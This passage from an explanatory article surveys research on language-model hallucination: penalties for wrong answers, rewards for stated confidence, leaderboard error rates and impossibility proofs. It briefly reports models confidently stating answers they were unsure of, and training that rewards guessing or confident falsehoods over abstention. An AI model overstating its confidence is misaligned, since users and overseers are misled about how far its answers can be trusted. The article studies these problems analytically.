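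When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every score. At L = 0, errors carry no penalty and abstaining makes no sense, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. At L = 1, the check helped even when the prompt did not mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check look worthwhile. Stating the penalty also let the models adjust to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once the prompt stated the rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

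The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty is of limited use when a model overestimates its chance of being right.

### Training models to report their confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise, so it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. This is one likely reason why calibration tends to get worse after such training, as it did for GPT-4 after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model write a confidence c between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

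$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score.

If the answer has probability a of being right, the average reward is highest when c = a, because the Brier score is proper. At that confidence it equals

$$a - a(1-a) = a^2$$

This increases with a, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The first term is needed because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

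The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score here, even though it is proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − ln 2, or −0.19, which is less than the zero earned by a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a suitable reward can be built from any bounded proper score, but the logarithmic score is unbounded.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed from two-thirds of the questions. The training used GRPO with no KL penalty, so its target depended only on the reward. With the new reward, the model reached 62.1% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.40 for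 the base model, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the new reward.

The trained model was still wrong on 38% of the HotpotQA questions. The gain was that its stated confidence told readers roughly how often to expect this, and software can turn the confidence into abstentions by withholding any answer below a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects this with error penalties. For a threshold t, it scores an answer y − t if c is at least t, and zero otherwise. A right answer therefore earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, which is the same ratio as in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Adding up the scores over all thresholds gives

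$$2\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = 2cy - c^2 = y-(c-y)^2$$

The last step holds because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. Training with Damani and colleagues' reward is therefore equivalent to training for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each.

Other rewards for confidence can fail because they are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and y, a model with a 70% chance of being right would minimize its expected penalty by reporting 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recently proposed rewards that are not proper, one of which is based on a smoothed version of this difference.

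*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, even with a proper reward, a model can learn only from the confidence values it generates during training. If the model writes "95%" after every answer, it never receives the higher reward that "40%" would have earned on hard questions.

### Current hallucination and abstention rates

Published hallucination rates can differ several-fold because they have different denominators. For SimpleQA, OpenAI reports errors as a share of all questions. Its figures, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce from the GPT-5 system card, are 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52% of questions, and 75% for o4-mini, which abstained on 1%. The same errors are 33% and 99% of the questions that each model did not answer correctly.

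The second method is the one that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses in its AA-Omniscience test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

and the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which corresponds to a penalty of L = 1.

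In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is nearly 60%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places for net score at different settings, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, they therefore get at most about two-thirds of the questions right, and abstain or give only partial answers on about a third or more.

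Which model is preferable depends on how serious an error is. If the scoring deducted 9 points for each error instead of 1, the same answers would give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of about −29, worse than never answering. A model told about the penalty might abstain more, though. A low hallucination rate also doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that answered 2 of 100 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, and abstained on the rest, would have the same rate.

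Models have improved rapidly on the test over the past year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. In an April 2026 version of the results, the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The current version of the test has dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions cannot explain the improvement.

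System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that progress isn't uniform. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without outside sources. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

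Error rates for ordinary conversations are much lower, partly because most questions are easier. A rate may be the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain an error. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an older model, reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can then copy a birthday it didn't learn in training. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining a better way to add knowledge than fine-tuning. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools improve factual accuracy, but notes that the benchmark tests artificial conditions and that Google's own model ranked first.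 Retrieval can't help with a birthday that nobody has published, and a model can misread a document or repeat errors in it.

### Is grading the main cause?

Kalai and colleagues' case for changing benchmarks depends on two claims: that accuracy scores favour guessing, and that this is a major reason hallucination persists. The arithmetic proves the first claim, but the SimpleQA experiment supports the second only indirectly. It shows that scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting one particular check. It doesn't measure how often developers have rejected such methods, or how much less their models would hallucinate if they had adopted them.

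Hallucination clearly has other causes too. Base models state unknown birthdays before anyone has graded their answers, because their training text states birthdays. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts creates new errors through ordinary cross-entropy training. GPT-5-mini also became much more cautious than its predecessor while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing, so developers can reduce hallucination without waiting for new benchmarks. The best evidence for the incentive explanation comes from training experiments that changed only the reward. Kang and colleagues got models to abstain instead of guessing, and Damani and colleagues greatly improved calibration. These experiments show that rewards matter in training, but not that public leaderboards are responsible for hallucination.

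In *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, Abbott objects that language models learn to produce fluent text, not valid statements, and that the lack of true/false labels in pretraining is enough to explain hallucination. He thinks that penalties for confident errors are inconsistent with the purpose of that training, and that hallucination is built into current language models. His description of pretraining is fair, but rewards for correctness supply the labels he says are missing, and they change how often models answer or abstain.

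The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* raises the harder problem of errors that a model can't flag because it has no indication that they're wrong. In a common riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate on this kid, he is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the prompt instead says that the mother died, the surgeon can be the father, but some models answered that the surgeon was the boy's other mother. The usual version was so common in their training data that they applied its answer to the new one. A penalty for errors reduces such mistakes only if the model's confidence is lower on them than on questions it gets right.

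Users may also dislike abstention. Someone who wants a biography may prefer one with a few mistakes to a refusal, and Becker and colleagues' most careful model refused half the time. A person comparing two responses may choose a confident falsehood over "I don't know" if it takes too much effort to check, and preference training would then reward the falsehood. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts, so a model that behaves well under stated rules still has to infer how serious an error would be in ordinary use. They also note that a choice between answering and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which may often suit users better than either.

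The Algorithmic Bridge also doubts that companies will adopt scoring that exposes their models' flaws while they compete for customers. Their reluctance would matter less if independent testers changed the scoring, as Artificial Analysis did with a net score that subtracts errors. The top score on its leaderboard rose from just above zero to 67 in about a year, but models also learned more facts in that time, so the rise doesn't show how much the scoring contributed.

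## Whether hallucination is inherent: the competing positions

Researchers who call hallucination inevitable can mean at least four different things, and evidence against one of these claims may leave the others untouched.

| Claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|
| Every model gives a wrong answer to at least one possible question | One model that never does |
| Every model errs at or above some fixed rate on the questions people ordinarily ask | A way to make the rate as low as one likes |
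| Every base model that fits its source well makes errors | A well-fitted base model that makes none |
| Every useful system makes errors | A useful system that abstains whenever it would be wrong |

The claim about possible questions would hold even for a model that gave one wrong answer in a trillion years of use, so it matters little to users. The claim about useful systems matters most to them, but it depends on what counts as useful. The lower bounds based on calibration support only the claim about base models. Several other proofs do not rely on calibration.

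### A truth that defeats every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. They define a model as any program that always finishes and outputs something. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

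Take three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | no | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The correct answers here are the opposites of the entries on the diagonal, so A is wrong on question 1, B on question 2 and C on question 3. The same rule works for an infinite list of models in which each stage of each model's training is listed separately. If questions can have more than two answers, one can also choose a correct answer to question i that differs from the answers of the first i models. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question.

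If a program can list the models, a program can also compute f. Xu and colleagues say all current language models can be listed, because the models' running time grows only polynomially with input length. No program can list all the programs that always finish, so for that larger class the proof provides a separate f for each model. The result holds for any architecture, training data or prompt. It also implies that a model cannot eliminate its errors by checking its own work, since a model with a checking step is still a model.

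Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of the real one. This is the weakest step in their argument, since they construct the ground truth f from the models' answers, and nothing in the proof suggests that the facts of chemistry or history follow such a construction. The proof shows that every model would get some possible truth wrong, but users need answers that fit the actual truth.

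Xu and colleagues also give concrete tasks that models cannot do, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ strings, and a model whose running time grows polynomially must fail once n is large enough. Replying that the list is too long is still an error under the formal definition, because the list is the only correct output. In their discussion, however, they accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem for individual models does not apply when a model can get information from outside, for example from a database.

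Later papers draw broader conclusions from the same method. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls hallucination "an inevitable feature of any learning system operating over open-ended domains". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the proof with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model outputs fails, and the paper also counts silence or refusal as failure. But no system could carry out this request, and "I can't do that" would be a true reply. The example shows that some tasks are impossible, but not that a model must state falsehoods.

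### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They allow truths that no program can compute, and show that there is then a single truth on which every model fails infinitely often. They object to the practical conclusions that other researchers and journalists have drawn.

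An infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users encounter an error about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one training method can make the probability of error as small as desired, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions, and every training answer must be acceptable. Developers who know how long questions tend to be can calculate in advance how much data is enough.

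The method is rote memorisation. The program stores the training questions with their answers and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, nearly every question that users ask is already in the training set. But the guarantee requires more training examples than there are strings of the relevant length. Even using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 characters, far more than the number of examples in any real training set. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement can be huge, and show that no method can do much better without assumptions about the truth. They offer the theorem as a rebuttal and do not recommend the method.

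They describe Kalai and Vempala's lower bound as applying when the training data and the real world have different distributions. This is a misreading, since the bound holds even when the training documents come from the source itself. The two results are still compatible, because for a fixed source the missing mass approaches zero as the training set grows, and the lower bound falls with it. The bound can remain large for any training set developers could actually collect.

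Suzuki and colleagues also count the empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. In the everyday sense, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, which a blank is not. By that definition, the memorising program never hallucinates, even with ten training examples, and more data only lets it answer more questions.

Their reply succeeds against anyone who infers a fixed rate of error from the diagonal proof. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it is caused by the data or the algorithm. They compare rare errors to data compression, where engineers accept codes that have a negligible probability of losing information. They concede that what counts as negligible depends on the application.

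### Avoiding errors while covering everything valid

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set up a game in which an adversary picks a language K (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known list of candidates. The adversary reveals the strings of K one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string it has not been shown, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid. The algorithm wins if it eventually stops making errors.

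Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm works for every countable list of candidates. Given only valid examples, it makes finitely many errors and then produces new valid strings forever. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that working out which candidate is K is impossible for most lists of interest. However, the algorithm may generate strings from an ever sparser part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of breadth was necessary.

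In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) respond with an example that uses a family of candidate languages. One is the set of all integers, and each of the others contains every integer from some starting point upwards, such as −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. If the first example is 0, an algorithm that always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen is never wrong, but it never outputs a negative number.

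Covering all of K is harder. Charikar and Pabbaraju judge an algorithm by what it would output if the examples stopped. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upwards. Since K may be the integers from 0 upwards, the algorithm must at some point reach a state in which it would output only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then reveals −1 and goes on listing larger numbers. Now K may start at −1, so the algorithm must again reach a state in which it would output only finitely many numbers below −1. The adversary reveals −2, and the process repeats.

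The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so K is the set of all integers. But the algorithm keeps returning to states in which its future output would miss infinitely many integers, so it never settles on covering K. A randomised algorithm cannot succeed even slightly more than half of the time. Some families are easier. If the candidates are the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer, an algorithm can list the integers in turn and cover K with at most one error.

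Kalavasis and colleagues prove a similar result for random training samples. They say a model has breadth if it gives some probability to every unseen string in K, and they show that a next-token model cannot have breadth and also make no errors when K cannot be identified from examples. In their account, a model lacks breadth when KL(p‖q) is infinite and makes errors when KL(q‖p) is infinite.

This connection also shows that the theorem implies little about error rates. Softmax gives every string a positive probability, so an ordinary language model has full breadth and makes errors in this sense whether its error mass is 30% or one in a trillion. Setting some probabilities to zero, as truncation does, could in principle remove the errors, but the theorem implies that no such method finds the right boundary for every K.

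Kalavasis and colleagues prove that full breadth without errors becomes possible for every countable list of candidates when examples are labelled valid or invalid. They take this as support for post-training with human feedback. In the family of integers, for example, an algorithm can assume that every integer is valid until it sees one labelled invalid. If K starts at −3, the algorithm will eventually see −3 labelled valid and −4 labelled invalid, which together identify K.

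The conflict also depends on how much breadth one demands. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) concludes that the conflict is inherent under every formal notion of breadth studied until then. Even the looser notions allowed a model to omit only finitely many strings or required its output to be closer to K than to any other candidate. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) requires only that a model produce a positive fraction of K, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings, and finds that a model can do this and still eventually stop making errors. Panigrahi and colleagues report that a later algorithm reaches a fraction of one half for every countable list of candidates. No algorithm can guarantee more, because strings it has already been shown don't count toward the fraction.

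An algorithm can cover a large fraction of K overall and still leave large gaps. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some countable lists, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large sparse holes in K. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026) still treats the achievable breadth as the central question. Panigrahi and colleagues construct an uncountable collection for which an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, but can cover only a vanishing fraction of K. Letting it hallucinate does not increase that fraction, whatever the rate.

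These results best support the idea that avoiding falsehoods reduces a model's range. They don't show that a useful system must state falsehoods, because few users need a system that could state every truth. But a guarantee of covering half of K doesn't help a user whose question falls in the other half.

### Choosing between models with truthful data

A different limit applies when a developer must choose from a fixed set of models. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) show in *No Free Lunch* that this limit arises even with only two models. Suppose one model always gives a certain person's birthday as 3 July and the other always gives 15 June. One of them is right, but the training text, though entirely true, never mentions this person. Whatever rule the developer uses to choose, there is a possible true birthday for which the rule picks the wrong model at least half of the time. When that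 happens, the chosen model always gives the wrong date, even though a perfect model was available.

Wu and colleagues consider this kind of example too artificial, since the training text has nothing to do with either model, so they construct a harder one. Each possible statement is a point on a line from 0 to 1. One model outputs random points from the left half, and the other outputs random points from the right half. In one possible world, every statement in the left half is true, but only a finite set of scattered points in the right half are true. In the other world, the halves are reversed. In both worlds, half of the training examples come from each side.

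If there are far more than 2n² scattered points, where n is the number of training examples, the sample will probably contain no repeats. It then looks the same in both worlds, so the developer has to guess which one is real. A wrong guess is as bad as possible, because a random point from a continuous line has zero probability of landing on one of finitely many true points. For any rule the developer uses to choose a model, there is a truth for which the probability of choosing a model that is always wrong is at least about a third.

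The developer can avoid this if they don't have to choose between the two models. A model that only copies its training examples makes no errors but produces nothing new. Wu and colleagues prove that a model can go beyond its examples if the developer knows enough about the form the truth can take. They measure how restricted that form is by the VC dimension, the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. For example, if the statements are numbers and the true ones are always those below some cut-off, the dimension is one, because a larger number cannot be true when a smaller one is false. A few examples are then enough to learn roughly where the cut-off is.

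Birthdays are the opposite case. Given one claim about each of a million people's birthdays, any combination of the claims could be true. The dimension is therefore at least a million, and the amount of data required in the worst case grows with the dimension.

The impossibility result also depends on forbidding abstention. If there were a third candidate that always answered "I don't know", and that answer counted as valid, the developer could avoid errors by choosing it. The theorem shows that a learner can't determine from truthful text alone which new statements are true, but it doesn't show that the learner has to make new statements.

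### Limited memory as a Bloom filter

Guo and Li rule out missing data as a source of error by assuming a closed world, in which every claim absent from the training data counts as false. A model with enough memory could then state what it had seen and abstain on everything else, so any remaining errors come from limited memory.

They compare such a model to a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that records a set of items in very little space. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To add an item, the software uses formulas called hash functions to compute a few positions in the row from the item, and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, it computes the positions again and accepts the item if all the bits there are 1.

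Suppose a Bloom filter stores "Ada Lovelace, 10 December" by setting bits 2 and 7, and "Alan Turing, 23 June" by setting bits 4 and 9. If "Ada Lovelace, 5 May" maps to bits 2 and 9, the filter accepts it just as it accepts the true date, although nobody stored it. A Bloom filter never rejects a stored item. With ten bits per item, a well-designed one accepts about 0.8% of other items, and the theoretical minimum at that size is about 0.1%.

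A Bloom filter's errors have the same pattern as the optimum that Guo and Li found under cross-entropy loss. They show that the minimum memory per fact is itself a KL divergence, in bits, from the distribution of scores on facts to the distribution of scores on non-facts. For a system that either accepts or rejects each claim, this becomes

$$(1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{f} + r\log_2\frac{r}{1-f}$$

where r is the share of facts it rejects and f is the share of non-facts it accepts. As f approaches zero, the memory required grows without limit unless the system rejects every fact.

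The formula also shows how much abstention can reduce errors. Suppose a chatbot accepts every fact and 0.1% of non-facts, the minimum possible with ten bits of memory per fact. When asked for the birthday of someone it has no information about, it checks all 365 dates and states any date it accepts. If the accepted falsehoods are scattered at random, it invents a birthday for 30% of such people. If it can forget half of its facts, the minimum share of non-facts it accepts falls to about one in four million, and it invents a birthday for only about one unknown person in 11,500. Limited memory forces a choice between errors and forgotten facts, so it does not impose any particular error rate.

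The result that removing the last errors takes unlimited memory also depends on the set of possible claims being infinitely large. Storing an exact list of a million facts among a trillion possible claims takes only about 21 bits per fact. Large models could store many such lists if they used all their parameters to do so, but Guo and Li argue that grammar, reasoning and other regularities take priority because learning them reduces the training loss more.

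Guo and Li's experiments illustrate the difference between parameter count and usable memory. Small networks of 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, trained from scratch on random strings, stored roughly two bits per parameter. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on random numbers and book identifiers, it stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. They trained only a small add-on to Qwen, so the lower figures don't measure the whole model's capacity. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final balance between memory and errors. Guo and Li also note that retrieval avoids the memory limit by storing facts outside the model.

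### Whether every output is a hallucination

Some critics argue that hallucination is inherent without relying on any of these bounds. In December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that in some sense "hallucination is all LLMs do". He called the models dream machines whose dreams we direct with prompts. In his view, we call a dream a hallucination when it turns out to be false, but the model does the same thing when its output is true.

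The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take a related view in their 2024 article *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without regard for its truth. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which is not. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, even when it is accurate. They object to the term "hallucination" because it suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

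The pretraining loss is good evidence for this view because it contains no term for truth. The model also calculates the next token the same way whether it produces a true date or a false one.

A model can produce true and false statements by the same process without all of them being equally unreliable. A clock runs by the same mechanism whether or not it shows the right time, and it still makes sense to ask how accurate it is. Predicting true text well requires a model to store many facts, and networks can develop internal signals that distinguish true statements from false ones. Post-training can also reward correct answers, which makes truth part of the objective. Calling models indifferent to truth therefore describes the pretraining objective much better than it describes everything a trained chatbot does.

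The view also gives no way to predict how often a model will be wrong. A model that stated only truths could still count as a bullshitter for Hicks and colleagues, and as a dream machine for Karpathy. If every output is a hallucination, the false outputs that users complain about need another name. Karpathy acknowledged this in the same post by distinguishing the language model from the assistant built around it. He said that people who complain about hallucination want the assistant to stop doing it.

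### Whether data and capacity are to blame

Others hold that the objective is sound and the errors come from too little data or too small a model. A model that perfectly fits an error-free source makes no errors, and Wu and colleagues extend this to imperfect fits. If the total variation distance between the model and a truthful source is at most ε, the probabilities they give to any set of texts differ by at most ε. The source gives falsehoods a probability of zero, so the model gives them at most ε. For example, a model within 0.01 of a truthful source hallucinates at most 1% of the time.

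On this view, the lower bounds measure scarcity. The singleton rate estimates how much of the source is missing from the training data, and the memory theorem quantifies what happens when facts do not fit in memory. Suzuki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a guarantee that fails only when the data or the algorithm is inadequate.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to the source requires a suitable class of models and enough data, and that nobody can verify either in practice because the source is unknown. Some facts will always be rare, however much text developers collect, so if scarcity causes hallucination, that cause will persist.

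The training objective also affects what a model does when it lacks a fact. Two models with the same data and capacity may both fail to learn a person's birthday, but cross-entropy training leads one to state a date anyway, while a penalty for wrong answers leads the other to abstain. Scarcity explains why neither model can give the right date, but not why only one gives a wrong date.

Model capacity can matter even when the loss penalises falsehoods directly, as it does in Guo and Li's experiments. This makes it hard to attribute hallucination entirely to the pretraining objective either.

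### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer stored questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and a calculator to solve well-formed problems such as 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

If its entries are correct and its calculator works, this system disproves the claim that every system must err on some question. It avoids each of the proofs for a different reason:

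| Result | Condition that the system does not meet |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The truth may be any computable function |
| Charikar and Pabbaraju; Kalavasis and colleagues | The model must cover every valid string |
| Wu and colleagues | The learner must choose between models that cannot abstain |
| Guo and Li | Memory is too small for an exact list of the facts |
| Kalai and colleagues | The model's probabilities roughly match the source |

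Xu and colleagues use a diagonal argument to claim that any model that answers questions outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. A calculator answers unlimited questions that nobody has stored, and the formal world in which it is wrong is one where 3 + 8 is not 11.

One objection is that Kalai and colleagues overstate the importance of calibration. Das and Srivastava showed that a model that outputs arbitrary new statements hallucinates whether or not it is calibrated. The database avoids this by repeating stored facts and abstaining on the rest, and the calculator avoids it by following the rules of arithmetic. Other kinds of miscalibration would not have prevented hallucination.

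A more serious objection is that people want chatbots to understand questions in any wording, combine facts and write about subjects that no database covers. A calculator shows that a useful system need not hallucinate, but it can't do these things. Even matching a freely worded question to a stored one can go wrong. If someone asks when Washington was founded, the system might pick the state when the person meant the city, and so give a confident false answer from an accurate database.

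A general assistant could abstain in such cases, but it would have to recognise them. Current models recognise only some of them, since even the most cautious still answer some difficult factual questions wrongly. None of the proofs sets a minimum error rate for an assistant that is free to abstain, but nobody has yet built one that answers as wide a range of questions as a chatbot without ever stating a falsehood.
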